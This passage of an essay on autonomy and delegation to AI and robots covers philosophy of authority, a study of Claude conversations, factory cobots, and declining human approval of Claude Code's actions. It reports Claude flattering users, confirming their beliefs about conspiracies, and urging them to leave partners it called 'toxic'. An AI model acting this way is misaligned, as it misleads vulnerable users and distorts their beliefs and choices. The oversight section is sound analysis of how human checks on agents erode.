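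Gradual delegation could have a similar result. A student might let an AI suggest her courses, then shortlist internships and later rank her job offers. Each time, she might read its reasons, find them convincing and agree. At 30 she could be an actuary without her or anyone else ever having considered whether she should be one. She would have exercised local autonomy at every step but very little programmatic autonomy.

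Delegating decisions can also increase autonomy. A father who hands over the bills, the shopping and the family calendar makes far fewer decisions, but if he uses his free evenings to train as a nurse, he has gained programmatic autonomy. The number of decisions a person delegates is therefore a poor measure of how much control they have over their life.

### Choosing to follow someone else's judgement

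People who follow a machine have usually decided to follow it, which supports the view that delegating is itself an exercise of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that people have to treat their own judgement about what to do as authoritative to form any intention, even if they merely judge that they should follow someone else's advice. A driver who obeys a navigation app uses her judgement once, when she decides to rely on the app, instead of at every junction.

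Procedural theories support this argument because they hold that a preference for depending on others can be as autonomous as a preference for self-reliance. A theory that rejects the argument by denying autonomy to everyone who freely and knowingly chooses to live under another's direction, including monks and soldiers, reserves autonomy for ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable.

But a person can have the authority to decide without having control. A president can hold office and still have to sign whatever the army demands. Similarly, an AI agent may need its user to click "approve" before it acts, but if she approves everything without reading it, her approval has little influence on what the agent does. The argument shows that people can delegate autonomously, but not that they remain in control afterwards or that every decision to delegate is autonomous.

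Political philosophers face a similar problem when they ask why anyone should obey the state. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets Robert Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy against Joseph Raz's reply. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes the problem as how it could be justified to subject one's will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception" of authority, has two main conditions. The "normal justification thesis" requires that people would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them if they let the authority guide them. The "independence condition" requires that, in the matter at hand, complying with those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

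Raz's theory concerns authorities that impose duties, which a navigation app does not do, but his conditions are still a useful test of when it makes sense to follow a machine. Suppose an app finds the fastest route on 90 out of 100 trips, while a driver on her own finds it on 70. If all she wants is to get home quickly, she does better by following the app. If she overrules it on a hunch on 20 trips, and these trips are no different from the rest, she can expect to find the fastest route on 14 of them, where the app would have found it on 18. Her total would fall from 90 to 86.

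This is why Raz holds that an authority's directive should replace people's own judgement about what to do, rather than be one more consideration to weigh. The driver gains by overruling the app only when she has better information, for example when she can see that the road ahead is flooded.

The independence condition excludes some delegations even when the machine would choose better. If the driver loves exploring back roads, she may care more about choosing her own route than about arriving early. Many people feel this much more strongly about choosing a spouse or a religion. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. One possible reason is that citizens value having a say as well as getting good decisions.

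Raz's conditions are harder to apply to decisions about personal values than to choices of route. A driver can compare arrival times, but a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner has no correct answers to check its advice against. The reasons that apply to her may also differ from the reasons she recognises, so a machine could satisfy the normal justification thesis while contradicting everything she believes about her own good. If the machine meets Raz's conditions, it is sensible for her to follow it, but she might still not be living by her own values.

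### Four hard cases

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to bind him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten the ropes. Frankfurt's account gives no clear verdict, because the song may make Ulysses wholeheartedly want to act on his desire to reach the Sirens. Christman's account handles the case better. Ulysses would presumably reject a desire that he knew came from the song, so the crew are acting on the wishes that are really his. On Oshana's account, he has little power while he is tied up, but he chose the ropes, the crew and the time of his release. A modern equivalent is a gambler who asks his bank to block payments to betting sites and to wait 48 hours before acting on any request to lift the block.

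According to *Who's in Charge?*, someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS has lost a skill but not empowerment, because people don't need that skill to perceive the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. This seems right for most sailors, who want to reach a port and still choose which one, but wrong for a sailor who went to sea because she loved steering by the stars.

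The conclusion also depends on how the researchers define empowerment, which is by what happens to people rather than by which capacities they have. In theories of autonomy that require competence, it matters more which skill a person loses. Someone who can no longer weigh conflicting reasons will struggle to decide well what else to delegate, whereas losing the ability to use a sextant doesn't prevent someone from making that decision.

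Thomas Hill's deferential wife is the most difficult example for accounts of autonomy based on endorsement. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to a new city for his career. He doesn't defer to her on other matters in return. She tends not to form her own interests and values, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. Andrea Westlund notes that the wife may be autonomous on Frankfurt's account, since she seems to embrace her role without reservation. Susan Babbitt disagrees, arguing that habitual servility defines the wife's sense of self, and that such a self cannot be autonomous. Westlund herself thinks women can be authentically committed to norms that subordinate them as long as they are answerable to others for that commitment.

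The Deferential Wife in Thomas Hill's "Servility and Self-Respect" is happy to defer to her husband and tends not to form interests of her own. A user who happily lets an AI assistant choose his clothes, friends and opinions resembles her. Letting it choose his clothes so that he can think about chess is different, because he is making time for an interest of his own. The husband also benefits from his wife's deference, and a company may likewise profit from users who depend on its assistant.

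The last case comes from real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who asked Claude to write their romantic messages, often over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation. Claude supplied the exact wording and emojis, estimated the chances of success, and advised when to send each message. Users accepted each message with few or no changes and immediately returned for the next.

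Although these users chose whom to pursue, they may have delegated more than the means, because most people want to be loved for who they are, and that depends partly on whether the words are their own. A user may think of a message as one that will work, without realising that sending it also means pretending to be someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, in one sense, people have not authorised an action if they are mistaken about what it amounts to.

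Sending borrowed words does not always reduce autonomy. People have long copied from poems and greeting cards, and someone courting in a second language may find that a machine-written draft says exactly what he meant. He can check the draft against his feelings, but a user who no longer asks whether a message is true has delegated both the wording and the judgment of what he feels.

### When delegation preserves autonomy

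These cases suggest that delegation preserves autonomy when people know what they are delegating, can take the decision back, have a delegate that acts within their values, and still choose their own goals. Each of these conditions has exceptions.

For their choice to be informed, people who delegate decisions to a machine can reasonably be expected to know which decisions it makes, how often it gets them wrong and whose interests it serves. Requiring them to understand how it works would be far too strict, because people often delegate when they lack expertise. Even the weaker requirement is hard to meet if they learn all of this from the machine. When a user asks an assistant whether to trust it, the assistant may be the source of both the user's habit of relying on it and the user's reasons for approving of that habit.

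Ulysses is an exception to the requirement that people be able to take a decision back, since the ropes would have been useless if he could have untied them. The requirement can allow irrevocable arrangements that a person designs in advance for a limited time and purpose, but it may still be too strict. Marilyn Friedman argues that people can autonomously rank their future autonomy below other things they care about, even when they choose to stay in an abusive relationship, though she considers them less autonomous than people who reject norms that devalue autonomy. On the other hand, the formal right to take a task back may be of little use. The shop manager who stopped checking her stock orders could cancel the software at any time, but after two years she would have to find the hours to write orders herself.

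It is also unclear which values a delegate should respect. The deferential wife gets what she values, and the same may be true of people with adaptive preferences, who have unconsciously adjusted their wishes to fit bad circumstances. People's values also change, and a machine that has learned someone's tastes may keep acting on them after they have changed. If it also selects their news, music and company, they may have fewer of the experiences that change people's minds. Christman's test helps here because it depends on whether people would still accept their values if they considered how they came to hold them.

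The requirement to keep the choice of ends is the hardest to defend without exceptions. A nun who vows obedience lets her superiors decide a great deal about what her life is for, yet it would be strange to say that no nun is autonomous. Relational accounts also emphasise that everyone learns what to care about from other people. But a nun chooses obedience as an end, usually after a long trial period, and can explain why. Someone who drifts into asking a chatbot what to want has made no comparable choice. Since ends and means are hard to separate, as the love messages show, this requirement is better treated as a matter of degree. The more a decision affects the standards by which people would judge its result, the stronger their reasons for delegating it need to be.

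### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, estimates how often conversations with a chatbot put users' autonomy at risk. Its four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the risk in the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a test set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. To protect privacy, the researchers looked for patterns in AI-written summaries of groups of conversations.

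One study defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the study mainly measured the potential for these distortions, and separately looked for signs that they had occurred.

| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Most common form | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
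|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI could lead the user to hold false beliefs | Flattering agreement with the user's beliefs | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | Verdicts on people's character | None detected |
| Action | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | Complete scripts, such as ready-to-send messages | 0.018% |

Of the conversations studied, 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300, had severe potential for distorting reality. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at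 least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. Users typically asked for these judgements and seldom challenged them. The potential for distorting reality usually increased during a conversation, while the other two kinds mostly stayed at the same level as users kept asking for verdicts or instructions.

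These rates count conversations with the potential for disempowerment, not people who lost autonomy. Delegating a value judgement or an action is enough to create that potential, so a conversation can count even if the user would endorse Claude's answer after careful thought. The researchers compare this to doctors, who have great potential to disempower patients because they control prescriptions and shape patients' understanding of their own health. Whether a doctor does disempower a patient depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interests, as the patient sees them.

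In roughly 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many later said they regretted it, which was the clearest sign of actual harm. Some said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These statements are close to what Christman means by alienation. But many of the messages led to rejection or conflict, and some users might have felt differently about the same words if the reply had been kind. In another group of about 50 cases, users acted on false beliefs that Claude had supported, for example by ending relationships, and most kept those beliefs. Regret is therefore a poor way to detect distorted beliefs, because people have to notice a mistake before they can regret it.

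The researchers think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, since many users who regret following Claude's advice never return to tell it. But classification errors could inflate the figures, especially for rare events. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of 1.5 million conversations contains about 1,140 severe cases, so wrongly flagging 1 in 2,000 conversations would add about 750 false ones. In one actual error, a search for users who treated Claude as their master also picked up users who wanted Claude to call *them* "Master".

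A separate sample contained more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise followed the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain it either, because rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Alternatively, as the models made fewer basic errors, fewer people may have left feedback about errors, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the sample. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

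Users were also more likely than average to give a thumbs up to interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Ratings were higher than average even where users had adopted false beliefs, but much lower where there were signs that they had acted against their values. Because companies use human preferences to train chatbots, the researchers tested how such training might affect disempowering answers. They had a Claude model generate 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to elicit such answers. They then used a standard preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, to choose among Claude's replies. This made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. The high ratings might reflect a considered wish to defer to Claude, or just the pleasure of hearing agreement. We can't tell which, because users rated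 whole conversations and never saw an alternative.

*Who's in Charge?* examined each conversation separately, so it is better evidence about single choices than about a person's life as a whole. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that emotionally expressive chatbots often do harm through a long series of exchanges in which each reply seems reasonable. They describe decisions "migrating" to the system, and list people with depression, people in coercive relationships and heavy long-term users among those often at risk. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often this happens. *Who's in Charge?* provides some indirect support, since potential for distortion was more common in conversations where users seemed vulnerable or dependent on Claude. But this may be because vulnerable people are more likely to ask a chatbot for this kind of help.

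### What people want to delegate

People's preferences can show which decisions they consider worth keeping. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues drew its tasks at random from 45 scenarios. Respondents rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel had the highest average score, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51, and 31.8% of the answers in this area were "none". Across all areas, 15% of answers were "all of it".

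The share of survey respondents who wanted to delegate everything was highest for communication, at 25.3%. Yet *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with the potential to distort users' actions were most commonly about personal relationships, often because Claude wrote the users' messages. People may think of routine messages when they answer a survey, but ask a chatbot for help with more intimate ones when they are anxious about what to say.

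Respondents who wanted at least some help also described how the AI should provide it. About two-thirds of usable answers mentioned assistance or collaboration, nearly half mentioned having the AI carry out the task itself, and a quarter mentioned both. One person wanted an agent to find possible appointment times but ask for approval before booking. Only 8.8% of answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did. Demand for final approval may be higher than this, since the question did not ask about it directly.

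Trust was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. Each additional point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting it to do about half a point more of the task. Respondents who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. After accounting for trust and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found no clear link between willingness to delegate a task and how strongly respondents thought it affected their long-term well-being or identity. This is weak evidence because the tasks were imaginary, but it casts some doubt on the assumption that people will instinctively protect the decisions that shape who they are. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted it to do more of that task. Using AI may have made them more willing to delegate, or they may have been more willing from the start.

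## Collaborative robots and control over one's work

Employers, more often than workers, decide which parts of a job to hand to a machine. A welder whose employer installs a robot usually has to work with it or leave, whereas a driver can switch off a navigation app she dislikes. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are a useful test of how employers' decisions affect workers' autonomy, because engineers build them to work close to people without a safety cage. The worker keeps a job, at least at first, but may lose control over how to do it.

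### What a cobot is

J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, professors at Northwestern University, invented the cobot in 1996, after General Motors began looking for ways to make robots safe enough to work with people. Their first machines had no driving power of their own, so the worker pushed a heavy load and the cobot steered it. Later models supplied some of the power too. Today's typical cobot is an arm, fixed in one place, that can lift a few kilograms. Factories use cobots to insert screws, apply glue, polish surfaces and pack finished goods.

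Conventional industrial robots work behind fences because they are strong and fast enough to injure people badly. Removing the fence requires some other protection, and in 2016 a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) described four kinds:

- **Monitored stop:** the robot halts when a person enters its workspace and stays still while they are there.
- **Hand guiding:** the person moves the robot's arm directly.
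- **Speed and separation monitoring:** sensors track the distance between the two, and the robot slows down or stops as the person gets closer.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch the person, but with too little force to injure them.

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in February 2025, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the new edition incorporates the 2016 specification. The edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Packaging News' *What's in a name?* reports that ISO says "collaborative" describes an application, not a machine. The same arm may be safe beside a person when it sorts foam chips but not when it holds a blade. Researchers and factories still mostly say "cobot".

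These protections give workers only limited control over the robot. A worker can make it slow down or stop by stepping closer, but can direct it only through hand guiding. Safety limits can also leave the worker dependent on the robot's pace. *Socially interactive industrial robots* (2025) describes an assembly task in which a robot running at the highest speed EU safety rules allow took about 50 seconds to finish its share of the work. The worker needed about half that time and then had to wait.

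### Dividing a task and sharing a goal

The philosopher Tom Sorell argued in 2022 that cobots "collaborate" with people only in the narrow sense of dividing up a task efficiently. The robot does the lifting, positioning and exact repetition, while people contribute adaptability and dexterity. Collaborators in the ordinary sense share a goal and coordinate their actions over time to achieve it.

Sorell gives the example of three people carrying a large piece of furniture up a steep, narrow staircase. Each has to keep track of the furniture, the walls, the others' grip and how much weight everyone is bearing. They can see when somebody is struggling, and they talk. Most cobots can detect a nearby hand, but they rarely adjust to a partner as sensitively as the movers do.

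Sorell also points out that human collaborators can disagree about methods or lose enthusiasm, and cobots can't. This means that a worker can't negotiate with a cobot. If one of the movers needs a rest on the landing, he can say so, and the others will probably stop. A worker who wants a cobot to run more slowly has to persuade a manager or a programmer.

Work can be good without being fully collaborative. Many assembly-line workers barely coordinate with their human colleagues either, and some may prefer a predictable machine to a moody coworker. The word "collaborative" matters more when an employer uses it to reassure workers about their future.

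### Teaching a robot by moving its arm

In 2012, Rethink Robotics launched Baxter, a two-armed cobot about six feet tall with a screen on its head that showed facial expressions. To teach it a task, such as placing parts on a conveyor belt, a worker moved its arms into the right positions by hand and pressed a button to save them. The developers put the price at about $30,000 and said a factory could unpack, train and start Baxter in under an hour, whereas conventional robots needed weeks or months of programming. They also reported that users thought of Baxter as a tireless apprentice that would free them for more interesting work. A smaller, one-armed model, Sawyer, followed in 2015.

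Sorell considers the comparison with an apprentice misleading. An apprentice learns slowly from a master and defers to the master's judgement, whereas Baxter copied a worker's movements almost at once and could then repeat them in the worker's place. With other cobots, a programmer first has to understand the worker's skill and express it in code. Baxter's designers deliberately removed that step, so workers could automate their own tasks without help.

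Sorell concludes that automation can harm workers twice, once by taking their jobs and once by deceiving them. His argument has five steps:

1. Managers and manufacturers tell workers that cobots will assist them and improve their jobs, not replace them.
2. Workers then help to introduce the cobot by guiding its arm, advising programmers or pointing out faults.
3. As the robot acquires their skill, the employer needs them less.
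4. The employer may then dismiss them, or keep them on for less skilled work.
5. Losing the job or the skilled work is one harm. Having helped to bring it about on the strength of a false assurance is another.

The third step is doubtful for the machines Sorell discusses, because a recorded movement is only part of a skill. One Danish company spent six months trying to make a cobot hold steel parts in a bending machine. Staff eventually noticed that the human operator unknowingly jiggled each part slightly at a crucial moment. They thought a cobot could learn to do this, but only much more slowly than the operator, and the company gave up. Baxter and Sawyer did not transform factories either. Their elastic joints made them safer but less precise, and Rethink closed in 2018.

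Sorell also gives no example of a worker who went through all five steps. In one of his main cases, welders helped an aerospace manufacturer automate a difficult weld, and a researcher who had studied the project told him that, as far as she knew, none of them lost their jobs. Sorell describes dismissal as a risk, and his argument establishes that risk but not a pattern of actual dismissals.

Another objection is that managers often can't predict how a cobot project will end, and one who sincerely expects to keep everybody but turns out to be wrong hasn't deceived anyone. But a manager who doesn't know what will happen shouldn't promise that jobs are safe. Sorell proposes telling workers, before they volunteer, that the project could make their skills superfluous and that its outcome is uncertain. This would remove the deception, although workers could still lose their jobs. It is harder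 to settle whether that loss wrongs them, since automating a job that injures workers can benefit them overall, especially if the employer finds them other work.

Newer methods of training robots make the third step more plausible. In May 2026, Dar reported in *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs* that workers in Indian factories were wearing head-mounted cameras as they sewed or assembled electronics. Developers use the recordings to teach robots grip, timing and hand coordination, which are hard to program. Some workers reportedly earn 250 to 350 rupees an hour for this, but many don't know who will own the data or how companies will use it.

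NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month packing aprons at a textile factory in Karur, had been told to wear a camera three times before she learned from a reporter what the recordings were for. She complains that the company told her nothing, whereas Sorell worries about false reassurance. In both cases, workers hand over a skill without the information they need to decide whether they want to.

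### What happened in factories

For *Boundary Crossings*, Pietrykowski and Folster (2019) interviewed owners, managers, engineers and production workers at three car-industry firms near Detroit. Their favourable account calls for some caution because Folster works for a distributor of the collaborative robots these firms bought.

At the largest firm, Uno Motors, cobots with cameras took over the inspection of engines for oil leaks and badly seated electrical connections. Bored and tired people often miss such faults, and each one can cost the company up to $7,000. Pietrykowski and Folster call this takeover of human tasks "displacement". Skilled workers gained new tasks controlling and maintaining the robots. The workers' union worked with the company to limit the effect on jobs, and in 2019 Uno announced a centre to train workers in the technology.

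Duo Global Technologies, a parts supplier with fewer than 100 employees, is their example of "enhancement". Its lead manufacturing engineer had never worked with robots, but the firm installed 12 cobots in four years, and he trained the production and maintenance teams to program them. When a job changed, staff unplugged, moved and reprogrammed a cobot without paying outside specialists. Output on large jobs rose from about 1,600 parts a day to 3,400.

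The third firm, Trio, makes car badges and runs more than 20 cobots, some of which workers have named after *Peanuts* characters. Most production supervisors can start the cobots' programs, many can interpret fault codes, and staff ask for cobots they have seen working in other departments. This is better evidence of how much control the workers have than the "expansion" of agency that Pietrykowski and Folster describe. They use that term largely because they count the robots themselves as agents, much as Latour did with door-closers. Employees said nobody had lost a job to a cobot, but Trio was so short of labour that it bused in temporary workers from 50 miles away. Employees might have felt less secure if workers had been easier to find.

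An ethnographer who visited 15 Danish manufacturers in 2019, more than half of them with under 250 employees, reported less positive results. Almost all of their 28 cobots came from Universal Robots, which also made the cobots in the Michigan study. Workers loaded the cobots' trays, removed finished parts and watched for faults, but nobody worked directly with a cobot while it was running. When managers asked operators to take on filling a feed tray, some replied, "do I really have to do that!"

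Technicians generally did better than operators. The technicians spent months or years getting cobots to work, learned new skills and often described the process as a kind of play. Operators were more likely to go from making things to servicing a machine. One welder told his managers that he would leave if he had to work alongside a cobot. Another person said that welding tubes carried more prestige than looking after a robot.

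Installing a cobot sometimes made people appreciate how skilled an operator was, but one company came to understand that skill by transferring it to the machine. A programmer there could not get a cobot to grind the edges of a glass plate until she had physically learned the technique from the person who did it.

Managers face pressure from several sides when they introduce cobots. For *Middle managers' agency in shaping socially disruptive technologies* (2026), Curzi, Callari and Lohse interviewed 26 managers at European manufacturers. They identify four ways managers influence the outcome: looking for suitable uses, winning support, deciding the initial division of work, and finding ways to use workers' practical knowledge. Many of the projects were still experimental. One manager said the company had spent tens of millions and installed just one system on a production line. Another said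 that cobots sometimes ended up behind a kind of fence because of safety concerns.

Several managers hoped that training workers to understand and maintain the robots would compensate them for the tasks they lost. Curzi and colleagues doubt that such training always improves workers' position, because it can also give them more responsibility. One manager said operators wondered whether the robot was there to support them or they were there to support the robot. Another said workers asked whether their pay would fall because a robot was sharing the job. Managers reported these concerns, and workers might have put them differently.

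Workers can also block a change. One manager described a volunteer who tried on an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that supports the body, and took it off after colleagues walking past laughed. The manager said the union would always defend a worker who refused such a device, and the company never managed to bring exoskeletons back to the shop floor.

Larger surveys suggest that robots reduce workers' sense of control on average. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev compared data from 14 industries in 20 European countries between 2005 and 2021. They estimate that doubling the use of robots reduces workers' perceived autonomy by 1% and their sense that work is meaningful by 0.9%, according to HRD's *Robots reduce meaningfulness, autonomy*. Autonomy in the food and drink industry would fall by an estimated 7.5% if it used as many robots as the car industry.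 These figures cover robots in general, and an average can conceal gains like those at Duo and losses like those of the Danish operators.

### Who sets the pace

Field studies can't easily separate the effect of a robot's pace from the other changes the robot brings. Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, tried to isolate this effect in an experiment with 20 people. Each participant filled one row of a board with coloured tiles while a robot filled the opposite row with matching colours. Before placing a tile, participants also had to count the T-shaped signs on its back.

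Each participant completed ten boards under each of three arrangements. In one, the participant chose the order in which to fill the slots, and the robot followed. In the other two, the robot chose the order. The "fast" robot worked one tile ahead, whereas the "slow" robot waited for the participant to place a tile before starting its next one. The robot's arm moved at the same speed in all three arrangements.

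| Arrangement | Average time between the participant's tiles | Reported workload compared with the fast robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participant leads | 6.8 seconds | Lower on all five measures: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration |
| Fast robot leads | 7.5 seconds | – |
| Slow robot leads | 8.5 seconds | Lower on mental demand and time pressure only |

Letting people lead therefore made the work feel easier and made them slightly faster. Slowing the robot down relieved some of the pressure but made the task take longer. Letting people lead made a difference even though they could decide only when to start and which slot to fill next.

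The experiment doesn't show that choice itself was responsible. Participants who led could ignore what the robot was doing, whereas those who followed had to watch where it put each tile, which may have tired them. Van Dijk and colleagues also cite studies in which people preferred a robot that took more initiative, although its initiative clearly improved performance in those studies. People may willingly give up some control if doing so improves performance enough.

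Even the participants who led had no control over the overall pace. The researchers allowed 90 seconds for each board under every arrangement, and anyone who finished early had to wait. Factories are often similar, because the time allowed for a task depends on other stages of production and on customers' orders. Managers can let workers choose the order of their tasks without changing the time allowed.

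### Paying less attention beside a robot

A worker can keep a task and still contribute less to it. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for the tendency to put in less effort in a team than alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether this also happens when the teammate is a robot. They asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long.

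One group worked alone. The other received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects, and had to check its work. The robot had not inspected the boards. The researchers had chosen the marks in advance. All defects were marked in the first 240 pictures, but five in the last 80 were not. Participants who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, compared with 3.30 for those who worked with the robot.

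Yet both groups seemed to try equally hard: they uncovered around 90% of each picture, searched for similar amounts of time and gave similar ratings of their own effort and sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people checking the robot's work kept moving the mouse but thought less about what they saw, though the study did not measure mental effort directly. The finding depends on only five defects, and the reported statistics suggest that it would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and a colleague, people who filled gift bags with cotton balls performed no worse with a robot than alone.

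The robot still made the team better at finding defects. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so the team would have found about 94 if participants left its correct marks in place. People working alone found about 77 (80%). A factory might reasonably accept some loss of attention for such an improvement. But the inspectors' role had shrunk to catching the robot's occasional mistakes, and they were worse at this than people who had no robot, apparently without realising it.

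### Pace, reprogramming and skill

Using similar robot arms from the same manufacturer, people at Duo gained more control over production, while some Danish operators ended up filling trays. The machine alone therefore can't explain the effect on workers' autonomy. The evidence suggests that this effect depends mostly on who sets the pace, who may reprogram the robot and who keeps the skilled part of the work.

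Workers who can reprogram a cobot can gain some control over the other two, because they can change its timing or take back a step that it does badly. But permission to reprogram it is not enough. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customisation, in which users change a robot's settings, from adaptation, in which the robot adjusts its own behaviour. Customisation keeps the decision with users but requires time, confidence and technical knowledge, which Duo provided through training. Adaptation saves users this effort, but a worker whose cobot adjusts its own speed may find the pace comfortable without having any say in it.

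Learning to program doesn't necessarily make up for losing a craft. Sorell uses a list of four things that make work good apart from pay: developing skills, belonging to a community, contributing to society and receiving recognition. A welder who starts supervising a robot still has colleagues and no longer has to redo faulty welds, but he stops using his main skill and may lose the recognition that came with it. Sorell thinks redesigning production so that workers keep using some of their existing skills is morally better than merely keeping them employed. Not every worker would agree. One technician at Trio, who had never programmed a robot, was delighted that he could build an automated system in a matter of weeks. If personal autonomy means living by one's own values, it matters whether a new role suits the person who has to fill it.

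It also matters whether that person can refuse. The Danish welder told his managers he would leave before working with a cobot, and he was still welding at the time of the study. Kirubakaran told NPR that packing was the only job she knew how to do.

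## What happens to human approval as trust in a system grows

Like the students who checked a robot's marks on circuit boards, many software developers now check a machine's work. They use coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer until they finish a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first needed its user's approval for each action. Anthropic has since published figures on how users responded, so Claude Code is an unusually well-documented case of people delegating both decisions and the checking of them. But Anthropic sells Claude Code, and some of the figures supported a change the company was about to make.

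### Before, during and after an action

Human oversight can take place before, during or after an action. With approval, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to allow it. With monitoring, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. With review, a person examines the result afterwards and corrects it if possible. Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up space on her computer, and it chooses to delete an old backup. If it needs her approval, she can prevent the deletion. If she is monitoring it, she may be able to stop it halfway. If she reviews its work that evening, the backup is already gone, and she can restore it only if she has another copy.

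Some oversight happens before there is any action to approve. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. A developer who never approves an action may therefore still have decided a good deal about what the agent does.

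Developers combine several ways of supervising agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end and 50.5% set limits in advance. But 40.2% also said they let agents run with little active monitoring, which one interviewee described as crossing his fingers.

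### From approving each action to approving none

In early 2026, Claude Code still required approval by default for every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Users could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published that February, examined how often they did so and how their other habits changed. It measured work in "turns", each of which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

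| Measure | From | To | Groups or dates compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with under 50 sessions; users with about 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Users with about 10 sessions; more experienced users |
| Length of the longest uninterrupted runs | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | Late September 2025; early January 2026 |
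| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August 2025; December 2025 |

Approval declined gradually as users gained experience, with no obvious point at which they decided to give it up. The agent's longest runs also grew steadily longer, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that users were also coming to trust the agent and attempting more ambitious work.

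These figures describe unusual users and runs. Only one turn in a thousand lasted as long as the "longest runs", while the median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest runs also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly. Everyone in the experience comparison had joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was using Claude Code very heavily. These people may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Some new users may also have approved each action only because that was the default setting.

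At least within Anthropic, trust in Claude may have been justified. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell. Staff may have intervened less because they had fewer mistakes to correct, in which case the fall is weak evidence of how closely they were watching.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an option that let an automated check approve actions for the user. By June, many users had found other ways to avoid approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that allowed certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically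 anything.

### Approval fatigue

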